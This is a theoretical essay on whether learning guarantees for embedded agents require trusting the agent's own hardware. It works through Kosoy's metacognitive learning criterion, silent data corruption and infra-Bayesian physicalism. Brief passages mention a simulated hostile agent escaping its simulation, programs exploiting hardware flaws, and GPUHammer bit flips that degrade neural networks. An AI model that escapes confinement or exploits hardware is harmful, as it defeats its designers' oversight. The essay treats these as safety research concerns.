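# Must an embedded agent trust its own computer? What learning guarantees assume about imperfect hardware

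## What an embedded agent is, and what it means to trust the computer

An embedded agent is an agent whose computations run on a physical part of the world that it reasons about and acts on. Examples include a robot with an onboard processor and a person with a brain. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when an agent can learn what its world is like and act well in it, usually simplifies the problem by placing the agent outside the world and assuming that its computations run exactly as specified. For an embedded agent, that is an assumption about physical hardware, which sometimes fails. It is not obvious whether proofs of learning need this assumption or could use a weaker one.

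Suppose an agent is considering a plan whose payoff grows by ten per cent a period for 53 periods, and it runs a short program to calculate the total growth factor. The correct answer, rounded down, is 156, but the machine returns 0 with no error message, so the agent chooses a worse plan. Running the program again gives 0 again, and because the agent never tries the original plan, it never sees anything that would correct the mistake.

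That wrong number comes from a real case. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to a single processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 every time, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. Facebook's software checked the size of each compressed file before unpacking it, treated a size of zero as an empty file, and wrote nothing out. The machine's system logs showed no errors. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to cut 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60.

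### Outside the world or inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference between the two kinds of agent with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because the game cannot affect it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

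Alexei is a Cartesian agent, connected to his environment only by actions and observations. (Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".) Such an agent cannot doubt its computer, because no state of the environment it models represents a fault in the computer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, as having a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, criticises AIXI for a related problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which she calls Cartesian privilege. AIXI judges how simple a theory is by how briefly it describes the agent's own actions and observations, whereas a physicist judges by the equations for particles and fields.

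Emmy has no such privilege. A particle that can damage a rock can damage the part of her that does the arithmetic.

### What a learning guarantee promises

The standard definitions, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets them out, start from an environment μ: a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy π is a rule that picks the agent's next action from the history so far. The hypothesis class H is the set of environments that the agent might be in. Each turn brings a bounded loss, and later turns count for slightly less, by a discount factor γ just under 1. Write L(π, μ) for the expected loss per turn, averaged with those weights. The regret of π in μ is then

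R(π, μ) = L(π, μ) − min L(π′, μ),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′. In words, regret is what the agent loses by not having known μ from the start. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment in H as γ approaches 1. As γ rises the agent has longer to live, in effect, and the turns that it spends exploring make up a smaller share of its life. A proof that this happens is a learning guarantee.

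The word "every" matters because an agent that does well on average over many possible worlds may still do badly in the one it inhabits. This is a main reason why *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for guarantees of this form. On Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact.

Some classes of environments are not learnable. Kosoy's example has two environments and one decision. In environment 1, action A puts the agent in a good state forever and action B puts it in a bad state forever. In environment 2, the effects are reversed. Suppose, for illustration, that the good state gives a reward of 1 per turn and the bad state gives 0, and that the agent picks A with probability p. Its regret is 1 − p in environment 1 and p in environment 2. These always add up to 1, so the regret is at least a half in at least one environment. A more patient agent does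 no better, because it must choose before it sees any evidence and the effects are permanent. Such an irreversible change is called a trap. The class is unlearnable because it contains both environments; if it contained only environment 1, the agent could learn it by always playing A.

Real life is full of traps, most obviously death, but most learning theorems assume there are none. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) allows traps and gives the agent a mentor. On any turn, the agent may ask what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's rewards and its own.

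Faulty hardware makes traps worse. Suppose environment 1 is the only possibility, so A is plainly right, but on the first turn the machine plays B instead with probability q. The expected regret is q however long the agent lives, even though it had nothing left to learn about its environment. Computing might itself be a trap, if running some program did lasting damage. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes ignoring that possibility for most programs, as an approximation.

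A guarantee also applies only when the true environment is in H, in which case the problem is called realizable. An embedded agent has trouble meeting this condition because it is too small to model its whole world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that even AIXI's class excludes environments that contain a second AIXI.

An agent can, in principle, do as badly as possible outside its class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* constructs a policy that has very low regret in every environment of a simple class but plays the worse action for as long as the observations follow one exact pattern. The pattern almost never lasts long in environments in the class, so the flaw adds almost no regret there. In an environment outside the class, the pattern may continue forever, and then the agent keeps playing the worse action. The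 example is contrived, as the post notes, but it shows that low regret inside a class does not guarantee low regret outside it.

A broken computer can take an agent outside the scope of its theorem in much the same way. The hypotheses in H describe how observations depend on actions, and none of them includes a processor core that returns 0 for 1.1^53. The guarantee no longer applies, whether we treat the defect as a fact about the environment that every hypothesis leaves out or as a change of policy, which would make the theorem about a different agent from the one running.

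### Where a proof relies on the machine

The trust assumption is that the agent's machine computes and reports what the theory specifies. It is a premise of a proof, and the agent need not have any belief about it. It has three parts: the machine's reports of its computations are true, the machine carries out the action the policy chooses, and its memory stays intact. Memory here includes the stored program, what the agent has learned, and its record of the past.

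A bandit is an environment in which each observation depends only on the action taken that turn, as with a row of slot machines. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that finite classes of bandits are learnable by a simple policy that usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the averages converge to the true expected losses, so the action with the lowest average is eventually the best one. The agent plays it nearly all the time, and its regret goes to zero.

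As an illustration, suppose this agent chooses between two levers with expected losses of 0.3 and 0.5, so each turn on the worse lever adds 0.2 more expected loss than a turn on the better one. The comparison throughout is with the best policy on a sound machine.

The agent needs true reports to get from averages to the best action, because the machine has to divide the totals and compare the results. If the machine always reports the larger average as the smaller, the agent settles on the worse lever and its regret tends to 0.2, even though its memory holds a correct record of every past turn.

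An embedded agent relies on its computer to carry out the action it chooses. If the computer randomly pulls the wrong lever on one turn in ten, the agent's regret cannot fall below 0.02, even if all its beliefs are correct.

The law of large numbers applies to samples that keep growing, so an agent that relies on it needs memory. If the stored totals vanish every hundred turns, the agent has to try both levers again after each loss. At least one turn in a hundred then goes to the worse lever, so the regret is at least 0.002. The agent will also sometimes rank the levers wrongly from such small samples, which adds to the regret.

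### How machines fail

A fault occurs whenever the machine departs from its specification, and what an agent can do about a fault depends heavily on whether it recurs.

Random faults occur by chance and disappear when the machine repeats the computation. In a likely example, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 pitched nose-down for four or five seconds without a command. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Single Event Upset*, by the solar research centre SIDC in Brussels, notes that no burst of solar protons was under way that day and considers the most plausible cause to be a stray cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a flight computer. This explanation calls for caution, because a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB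 operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, relays preliminary American data indicating that the event likely happened during a switchover between flight computers. If a particle was the cause, this was a random fault in execution, in which a control surface moved without a command.

Facebook's core had a persistent fault, one that recurs on the same input. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that silently corrupt results. Among processors known to be defective, the median rate in tests was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. They also note that software engineers typically assume the hardware always works.

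Random and persistent faults are harder to tell apart in practice than the definitions suggest. The chips that Mitra and colleagues describe err repeatedly, but not on every run, because temperature, voltage and internal state vary. The Facebook fault also looked sporadic until the engineers ran the job as a single thread on the faulty core. Persistent faults also differ in how widely they spread. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on testing processors, separates electrical defects, which affect one chip or a few, from logic bugs, which affect every chip of a given design. Comparing results with a second chip of the same model can expose an electrical defect but not a logic bug, because both chips have the same bug.

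Adversarial faults are caused by an attacker who chooses where they occur. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that one program on a shared graphics processor can flip bits in another program's memory by accessing neighbouring memory rows very rapidly. With the memory's error correction switched off, a single flipped bit cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 per cent. The damage depends on which bit flips. Most flips would barely alter a stored weight, but flipping the top bit of its exponent turns 0.01 into roughly 655. An attacker can search for that bit, which a cosmic ray would hit only by chance.

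Running a computation twice and comparing the answers usually catches a random fault, but it misses a persistent fault that gives the same wrong answer both times. An adversary may also be able to corrupt the comparison.

### Necessary, sufficient or replaceable

The bandit proof shows that the trust assumption is sufficient, given realizability and the absence of traps, but not that it is necessary. To prove necessity, one would have to show that no agent can have a learning guarantee on a machine that violates the assumption. That means that for every policy the machine was meant to run, some hypothesis in the class would leave the regret above zero. The two-lever calculations show only that one simple policy fails under faults chosen to hurt it. A cleverer policy or a milder fault might give a different result.

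The assumption could be replaced if a weaker one, true of every sound machine and some unsound ones, still implied the guarantee or one nearly as good. The weaker assumption might limit how often reports are false, allow random faults but not persistent ones, or require only one small component to be reliable.

Realizability has already had this kind of scrutiny, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that it is "not totally necessary" for Bayesian reasoning. We can treat each hypothesis as an expert h with a starting weight w. The agent's probability for any sequence of evidence is then at least w times the probability that h gave it, so the agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds the expert's by at most log(1/w). For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits over the agent's whole life, whether or not any of the experts is right. This guarantee is weaker than what realizability provides,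 because the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. The bound also covers only predictions. The optimality results for AIXI's actions still assume that the truth lies in the hypothesis class.

The bound also depends on the unstated assumption that some machine multiplies and compares all those weights correctly. Few authors directly ask whether an agent can learn without that assumption. Kosoy comes closest to answering that it cannot, with a learning criterion that assumes a trusted simulator, the component that runs programs for the agent and reports their results.

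## Kosoy's learning criterion, which assumes a trusted simulator

Kosoy wrote her criterion for infra-Bayesian physicalism, her and Alexander Appel's theory of agents that reason about which computations the universe runs. She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one. The physicalist version builds on the metacognitive agent, an idea from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

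A metacognitive agent has two interfaces. The external interface, which every agent has, lets it act on the world and observe the results. The internal interface lets it run any program it chooses and read the output, so it can learn about programs by trying them.

### Learning about programs instead of the world

In a world with traps, trying things out can be fatal. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will carry a lorry cannot drive one across and start again if the bridge falls, but she can safely simulate the crossing ten thousand times. Kosoy's case for learning about computation relies on this difference. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs does no lasting damage. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about what programs output.

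An engineer's simulation of a bridge shows only what the model of the bridge implies, and the model may be wrong. Kosoy's agent is limited in the same way by its prior. Suppose action A is right in environment 1, action B is right in environment 2, and the wrong action leaves the agent in a bad state forever. If the agent's prior gives environment 1 a probability of 0.7, the best plan given that prior is A. If the real environment is 2, the agent ends up in the bad state, and no amount of computing would have helped. So the guarantee Kosoy wants compares the agent with one that has the same prior about the physical world but already knows the relevant facts about computation, rather than with one that knows the true environment.

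Those facts are useful because planning is hard even when the prior is known. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The agent can store its prior as a program that generates possible worlds. A plan's average performance under the prior is then a fact about the program's output, which the agent can investigate by experiment.

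One suggestion for how to do this comes from research on automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of states. Some algorithms can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if they can check its output on a given input and get a counterexample whenever their guess is wrong. A metacognitive agent can find an output by running a program, and it can look for counterexamples by running randomly drawn programs and comparing the results with its guess. Both methods require the machine to produce correct outputs.

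No computable hypothesis can describe the outputs of all programs, so the problem is never fully realizable. This is one reason to use sets of distributions, which can specify the outputs of some programs without specifying the rest.

### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

Kosoy's criterion applies to an agent with three modules. The Simulator is a universal computer that runs thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner is the learning algorithm, which starts and stops programs on the Simulator and reads the resulting reports. The Controller is a second universal computer and the only module connected to the agent's sensors and motors.

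The agent's life has two phases. In the training phase, which lasts τ steps, the Learner works with the Simulator and at the end writes a program. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs that program and interacts with the world in real time. A walking robot built this way would spend its training phase simulating gaits, with no information from its legs or cameras, and would then walk using whatever program the Learner had written.

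Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any program and that any program that eventually stops will finish quickly when τ is large. She leaves the formal statement of these assumptions open. The Simulator's reports have to arrive as well as be correct, because if a program stops but the Simulator never passes on the result, the Learner cannot tell that program from one that runs forever.

The modules correspond roughly to the three parts of the trust assumption. The Simulator's reports have to be true, the Controller has to carry out the chosen program, and the Learner has to retain its transcript, which records its commands and the Simulator's replies. Kosoy discusses trust in the Simulator and the Controller, but she assumes the Learner can be trusted because its source code is part of what defines the agent.

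### Which possible universes count

Kosoy uses what she calls counterpossibles to say what would happen if the Learner behaved differently. Each counterpossible assigns an output to every program, and all but one are mathematically false. In a false one, a program that adds 2 and 2 might output 5. An agent that has not yet run a program cannot rule out every wrong output, so it has to treat many counterpossibles as possibly true.

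The three modules are programs too, so each counterpossible also specifies how they behave. A policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of the Learner's next command for any transcript so far. To find what would follow if the Learner used a given policy, one looks at the counterpossibles in which it uses that policy. A metapolicy, written M, assigns a policy to each length of training.

A counterpossible is consistent with M at training length τ if it meets two conditions:

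- Past condition: for every training length shorter than τ, the Learner does what M prescribes on every transcript.
- Output condition: for every training length up to and including τ, and for every history of actions and observations, the Simulator, Learner and Controller together give the same probabilities of action as they would if M took the Learner's place.

The output condition assumes that the Simulator can be trusted. In a given counterpossible, the Simulator's replies follow from its source code and from what programs output there. If program P outputs 1, a working Simulator reports 1, so the output condition places no requirement on what the Learner would do after a report of 0. The past condition covers every transcript, including those that no working Simulator would produce.

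### The regret inequality

To make Kosoy's inequality easier to read, let Θ be a hypothesis about computation, H the class of such hypotheses, and l(τ) the loss at training length τ. The loss is between 0 and 1 and depends on which computations the universe runs.

F(π, τ) is the expected loss if the Learner follows M at all shorter training lengths and policy π at length τ. The loss is set to zero in every counterpossible inconsistent with this behaviour, and the expectation is then taken under the worst distribution that Θ and the agent's prior about the physical universe allow.

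d(π, π′) is the total variation distance between two policies, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, whatever replies the Simulator might make.

X(τ) is the expectation, under the same beliefs, that the universe contains at least one copy of the agent that followed M up to τ.

The metapolicy M meets the criterion for Θ if

∑ min [F(π, τ) + d(π, M(τ))] ≤ ∑ [min F(π, τ) + X(τ) · ε(Θ, N)],

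where both sums run over training lengths from 0 to N − 1, both minima run over all policies π, and ε(Θ, N) goes to zero as N grows. A learning guarantee requires this for every Θ in H.

On the right-hand side, min F(π, τ) is the loss of the best policy for someone who already believed Θ. The term with ε is the regret the agent may add to that loss. Dividing the inequality by N gives a bound on average regret, and this bound goes to zero as training lengths increase. Multiplying ε by X(τ) makes the requirement stricter, because regret must then be low even given that the agent exists. Without X(τ), an agent with only a one in a hundred chance of existing could behave badly in the universes that contain it and still satisfy the inequality, because its losses there would hardly affect the average.

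The left-hand side allows for a small correction to M's policy. Suppose that at some training length the best policy has a loss of 0.20, and M's policy is 0.03 away from one with a loss of 0.21. The left-hand side is then at most 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24, so that training length adds no more than 0.04 to the total regret. For the average regret to go to zero, M's policy must be close to a near-optimal one at nearly all training lengths.

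Kosoy needs this correction because the Learner has to use randomness. Suppose the Learner estimates a plan's value by simulating it on a fixed list of cases. Murphy, the imagined adversary who picks the worst distribution in infra-Bayesianism, could make programs behave well in exactly those cases and badly elsewhere. Random sampling prevents this, but occasionally produces an unlucky draw. If the probability of an unlucky draw is 0.001 and the universe contains a million copies of the agent, about a thousand of them will get one, and the loss may depend on those thousand. The correction treats M as a nearby policy that never makes unlucky draws and adds a penalty of 0.001.

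The comparison also replaces M with the alternative policy π at only one training length at a time, ignoring any effects of the change at greater lengths. Kosoy chose this so that one bad decision early in computational time could not act as a trap for all later ones.

ε may depend on how complex Θ is and how much computation it takes to test Θ. The criterion doesn't cover programs that never stop, because a program that has run for a million steps might still stop on the next one.

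The criterion defines what it would mean to learn, without proving that any algorithm succeeds. Kosoy presents the inequality as a candidate for the ultimate standard for designing agents. Whether a practical Learner can satisfy it for a rich class H is a separate problem.

### A copy with a faulty Simulator

Kosoy's definition fixes only the behaviour of the three modules together, although it would have been simpler to fix the Learner's behaviour directly, on every transcript at length τ. Kosoy gives three reasons for this choice. First, it leaves out the side effects of running programs on the Simulator. Second, learning requires trusting the Simulator's reports, so the policy should apply only to copies of the Learner that are actually connected to the Simulator. Third, if the agent could not trust the Controller, the symbols that the agent treats as actions and observations would lose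 their connection with anything outside, though Kosoy adds that learning as such does not need this.

That remark makes sense because the Learner gathers all its evidence before the Controller starts, so a broken Controller cannot corrupt what the Learner learns about programs. It can still make that knowledge useless, just as a robot that has learned how to walk may fall over if its motor signals reach the wrong legs.

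Kosoy does not say what happens to a copy whose Simulator is faulty, but her definitions imply an answer. Suppose program P outputs 1 and a faulty Simulator reports 0. Under the output condition, the transcript with 0 counts only in counterpossibles where P outputs 0. In those counterpossibles the Learner should plan on 0, and a good metapolicy makes it do so. The copy with the faulty Simulator runs the same code on the same transcript, so it also plans on 0. It would do well if P output 0, but the criterion sets no limit on its losses given that P actually outputs 1. If its Simulator ran on the core that computed 1.1^53 as 0, the copy would expect 53 periods of growth to wipe out its investment.

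A faulty Simulator may also produce a transcript that fits no counterpossible, for instance by reporting 0 and later 1 as the final output of the same program. A cautious Learner might then write a program that keeps the robot still, and a reckless one might write a program that walks it into a wall, but both have the same regret under the criterion. Their behaviour at shorter training lengths can affect the loss, because the past condition covers impossible transcripts, but it affects the best alternative policy equally and cancels out of the comparison. An engineer who wanted safe behaviour after a detected fault would have to add it as a separate requirement.

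The definitions allow for some faults that the designers know about. The output condition uses the Simulator's source code, which a designer could write to describe a flawed processor exactly, including the powers it computes wrongly. The criterion would then cover a copy running on that processor. The flaw might still violate the assumption that the Simulator can run any program, but the Learner might be able to satisfy that assumption by finding another way to get the same result, such as multiplying 1.1 by itself 53 times. Kosoy's definitions therefore require trust that the hardware matches its description and that the machine described can compute everything the agent needs.

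### Two worlds with the same transcript

Kosoy explains a choice in a definition by stating that learning requires trust in the Simulator, but she gives no proof. A short argument, which is not hers, partly supports the statement.

Suppose the agent wants to know the output of a program, which is either 0 or 1. Its machine is either sound or inverts the answer on every run. There are four possible worlds:

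| True output | Machine | Report on every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 1 |
| 0 | inverting | 1 |
| 0 | sound | 0 |
| 1 | inverting | 0 |

In the first two rows, the agent sees a 1 each time it runs the program, whatever it does, so it must behave the same way in both worlds. Let p be the probability that it ends up guessing 1. Its chance of error is 1 − p if the output is 1 and the machine is sound, and p if the output is 0 and the machine inverts. These add up to 1, so the chance of error is at least a half in one of the two worlds, however many times the agent runs the program. If every wrong guess adds a loss of 1, average regret in that world never falls below a half, so no learning guarantee can cover both worlds.

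The arithmetic is the same as for the two-environment trap, but the cause is different. In the trap, the agent has to commit before it has any evidence, whereas here it can experiment for as long as it likes, but none of the evidence is relevant to the question.

The argument assumes, among other things, that both worlds belong to the hypothesis class. If the designer excludes the world where the output is 0 and the machine inverts it, an agent that sees a 1 can believe it.

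The reports must also be the agent's only evidence. If the agent could bet on the output and see whether it had won, one bet would settle the matter. In Kosoy's design this premise holds throughout training, because the Learner receives nothing from outside. It may fail during deployment, when the Controller's program can react to what it observes. A design that let the Learner check its conclusions against the world would need less trust in the Simulator, but it would also expose the Learner to traps in the world.

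Another premise is that the machine inverts every time. If it inverted each run independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the agent could take a majority vote over many runs. In general, if D is the total variation distance between the transcripts that two worlds produce, the error in at least one of the worlds is at least (1 − D)/2. Constant inversion makes D equal to 0 and the bound a half, while occasional random inversion makes D approach 1 as the runs accumulate, so the bound approaches 0.

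The argument also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every world. A Bayesian agent that considers the two outputs equally likely, and is 99 per cent sure its machine is sound, will believe the report and be wrong 1 per cent of the time on average. Many people would accept that error rate, but in the world where the machine inverts the output, the agent is wrong every time and no observation will lower its confidence in the machine.

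A guarantee therefore requires less than full trust. If every world in the class had an inverting machine, every report would be false, but the agent could reverse them all and do just as well as with a sound machine. The guarantee requires that no two worlds in the class produce the same transcripts but call for different actions. One way to meet this requirement is for the reports to be true, as Kosoy's assumption about the Simulator ensures.

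### What known answers can expose

An agent that already knows some answers can test its machine. For example, it can run a program that obviously outputs 0. If the machine returns 1, the agent learns that the machine inverts its outputs and can correct all the machine's other reports. One known answer is enough to distinguish all four worlds in the table, provided that the machine treats every program alike.

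The agent can use logic to check the machine's outputs without outside information. Suppose that P outputs 1, Q outputs 0, and a third program outputs 1 only if P and Q both do. The third program's true output is 0. The inverting machine reports 0 for P, 1 for Q and 1 for the third program, which cannot all be right because the third program outputs 1 only if P does. The Learner has to do this small piece of reasoning itself, and the reasoning becomes the part that must be trusted.

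Neither method detects a machine that is wrong about only one input, if the agent cannot check that input independently. Suppose the correct output of the program in question is 1 in one world, where the machine is sound, and 0 in another, where the machine inverts the output of this program alone. In both worlds all the tests come back correct and the agent sees a 1 for this program, so the error is again at least a half in one of them. The Facebook core was nearly such a machine, since an engineer who tested it on 1.1^52 would have found nothing wrong.

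Random tests help with more widespread faults. If a machine is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that it passes 500 random tests is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. Random tests can show that errors are rare, which is enough for an agent whose decisions depend on many programs, each contributing a little. They are almost no help when a decision depends on one particular program. If the machine is wrong on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding an error. Random tests also require independent answers to randomly chosen questions, but the agent uses a Simulator because it cannot work out most answers without one.

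Logical checks cannot catch every error either. If a machine reports the wrong output for P and adjusts its reports on every related program to match, it behaves exactly like a sound machine in some false counterpossible. The agent can rule out this kind of misreport only if it can rule out that counterpossible. In her notes on metacognitive agents, Kosoy requires counterpossibles to obey only weak rules of consistency, because rules strong enough to single out the true mathematics would make learning intractable. If the agent still considers many counterpossibles plausible, there are many possible misreports it could not detect. Accidental faults are unlikely to be so well coordinated, but an attacker who controlled the Simulator could try to coordinate false reports.

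Her remark about random sampling does not remove the difficulty. Sampling protects the Learner from a mathematics that happens to be unhelpful at the sampled points, but only if the machine returns correct results at those points.

### Side effects that the criterion ignores

The criterion fixes only the joint behaviour of the three modules, so it leaves out the effects of running a program. Some of these effects are physical, and others are moral, since a simulation detailed enough to contain a suffering mind would be bad in itself. Kosoy ignores both kinds because counting them would usually be incompatible with the unlimited experimentation that learning needs.

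*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an agent that dogmatically believes its computations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent, which could then escape from the simulation. Kosoy also concedes that the approximation probably fails for some programs, such as code that exploits a weakness in the hardware. She suggests varying the precise code slightly at random each time. An exploit usually depends on exact details, so the agent would be unlikely to run a working one by accident. She compares this with quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the best.

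Kosoy defends the criterion by arguing that nothing inside the training phase can observe the outside world, so a program there is unlikely to learn how to mount a cyberattack. During deployment, any danger would come through the program the Controller runs, and the optimization accounts for that program's behaviour. She adds that the agent might become safer by modifying itself and that its designers could give it the means to do so, though she thinks this would probably need a carefully shaped prior.

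The point about isolation is stronger against deliberate attacks than against accidents, because a program needs no knowledge of the world to overheat a processor or to access memory in a pattern that flips neighbouring bits. Such side effects also threaten the Simulator's reports. If one simulation corrupts the memory of another, the Learner receives a false result. Kosoy treats the harmlessness of computing and the reliability of the Simulator as separate reasons for her definition, but on real hardware a failure of the first assumption can cause the second to fail.

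The damage could spread further in a metacognitive agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that such an agent could use what it discovers about programs to improve its own learning algorithm. A false report about which algorithm works best would affect everything the agent learned afterwards, even if every later report were true.

### Trust and updatelessness

Kosoy ignores some copies and some effects, which departs from a principle that many people in her field find attractive. An updateless agent chooses a single policy for all situations, using the beliefs it started with, and never discards a possibility because it has turned out to be false. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, describes how this can interfere with learning. A reliable predictor tosses a coin once. It lands tails, and the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week, forever.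 If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 every week that it predicted the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that started out giving heads and tails equal chances keeps paying long after it learns that the coin landed tails. The essay also gives a version in which a digit of a mathematical constant replaces the coin, so the agent keeps paying for the sake of a world that was never mathematically possible.

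Kosoy expects her agents to stop paying if the requests use the same mathematical coin indefinitely, and to pay if each request uses a new one. She credits Demski with noticing the conflict and thinks this arguably settles it, but she leaves the precise conditions for further research.

Faulty machines create the same conflict. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives equal weight to copies with sound Simulators and copies with inverting ones. The agent must choose a single response to a report of 1 for both groups. Across all the copies, the report carries no information, so the agent gains nothing by running the program. Kosoy applies the policy only to copies connected to the real Simulator, which excludes the misled copies from the calculation and makes the report useful again.

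Kosoy defends her departures from updatelessness with an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these decision theories. He called a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. On this view, an agent should not be judged worse for the side effects of its thinking or for the exact probabilities with which it randomizes. The defence is weaker for faulty reports. A copy that believes a false report suffers because of what it decides to do, so leaving such copies out of the theory cannot be justified on the grounds that they were penalized only for how they think.

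*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a more modest defence of assuming that the world has no traps. The essay does not accept the assumption as true, but exploring a world that might contain deadly traps is not rational, so a theorist who wants to study learning may need to assume there are none. Trust in the Simulator can likewise be read as a condition that makes learning possible to study, with no claim that real machines satisfy it.

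### Moving the assumption into the hypotheses

Kosoy's further notes on metacognitive agents suggest another place to put the assumption. They divide the agent into a core, which makes the decisions, and an envelope, which runs programs for it. Each hypothesis jointly describes what programs output, what the outside world does, and what the envelope sends to the core. Kosoy places regret under such hypotheses between two simpler standards. The first measures only outcomes in the outside world and ignores the truth about programs. It is too weak, because an agent that sends the envelope good queries can get better results than the standard requires. The second compares the agent with one that already knows every program's output, which is usually impossible to match and leads back to agents like AIXI.

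In this version, a hypothesis could include mistakes by the envelope. Kosoy does not develop this possibility, but the form of her hypotheses appears to permit it. The criterion with three modules, by contrast, applies a policy only where the Simulator works as its source code specifies. The two-world argument still limits what such an agent could learn. A class of hypotheses that contained every possible pattern of mistakes would be unlearnable, but one limited to occasional random errors, or to errors that known answers would reveal, might be learnable. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the metacognitive framework seemed increasingly important but had not yet been analyzed in depth.

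A related note shows how such an agent might handle traps. The agent's prior is too full of traps to learn from, but the agent can compute the prior's predictions for any history. It treats those predictions as programs, runs them, and looks for a simpler description of the world that is good enough to plan with. For example, it might find a rule for recognizing actions that cause no lasting harm, then explore freely among those actions. A single false report that an action is safe would make this approach fail, because the agent would discover the mistake only by taking the action.

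Whichever version one prefers, someone has to establish that the machine is good enough, and Kosoy gives that job to the designers. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares a proof about an agent with a proof that a security protocol is safe, which does not protect a user whose password is easy to guess. The proof reduces the problem to checking its assumptions, and the checking may require physics as well as computer science. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy says she would expect to have similar evidence that her own AI was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its makers intended. That evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been tested by computational experiments and by other sciences. For the Simulator, people would have to test the processors before the agent starts to learn, to establish that the hardware computes what the Simulator's source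 code specifies. It is not obvious how far a machine can depart from that code and still count as running it.

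## Whether a faulty machine still runs the agent's program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind Kosoy's criterion, contains an exact test for whether the universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel published it in late 2021 for agents that have to find themselves in the world, since a physical description of particles and fields doesn't mark which of them make up the agent. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that her agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If that universe is the real one, the agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. It can more or less ignore a universe that never runs the code.

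An agent that looks for itself in this way needs a definition of what counts as running its program. The definition has to settle the cases between a processor that gets one operation in a billion wrong, which presumably still runs the program, and a brick, which presumably doesn't.

### What a physical history settles

The theory begins with a set Γ of counterpossibles like those in Kosoy's criterion. Each one assigns an output to every program in some finite collection. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives the example of 7 × 9, which is 63 in some elements of Γ and 16 or 42 in others.

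For a complete physical history of a possible universe, α is the set of elements of Γ that fit that history. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, only elements that make the product 63 fit. If an element that makes it 16 and one that makes it 42 both fit, then nothing in the history depends on the product. Nobody works it out or lays out 63 objects in seven rows of nine. According to α, the universe runs a program when all the elements of α agree on the program's output. A history might also depend only on whether the product is odd, which would rule out 16 and 42 without singling out 63.

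A program therefore runs if something physical would have to be different for its output to be different, and the machine's parts need not resemble the lines of the program. Kosoy notes that the universe runs either both or neither of two logically equivalent programs. So a flipped bit in the agent's stored code would leave the original program running if it changed none of the outputs. A flip that changed the outputs would replace the original with another program, and an agent searching the universe for its original code might not find itself. The theory assumes that the agent knows its own code. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the code as a topic for later work, though Kosoy has since suggested that the theory may not need it.

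### The bridge transform

An agent doesn't start out knowing α. It starts with a hypothesis, Θ, about how the outputs of programs go together with physical states. Formally, Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is an element of Γ and x is a physical state. The weights in a distribution may add up to less than 1, so a calculation can discard some of them. The bridge transform turns Θ into a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x), and it admits every distribution that meets two conditions:

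- Membership: y belongs to α in every triple that has positive weight. The true outputs must be among those that fit the physical history.
- Substitution: choose any rule that replaces elements of Γ with elements of Γ. Apply it to y in every triple, leaving α and x as they are, and discard the triples whose new y lies outside α. The remaining weights on y and x must form a distribution that belongs to Θ.

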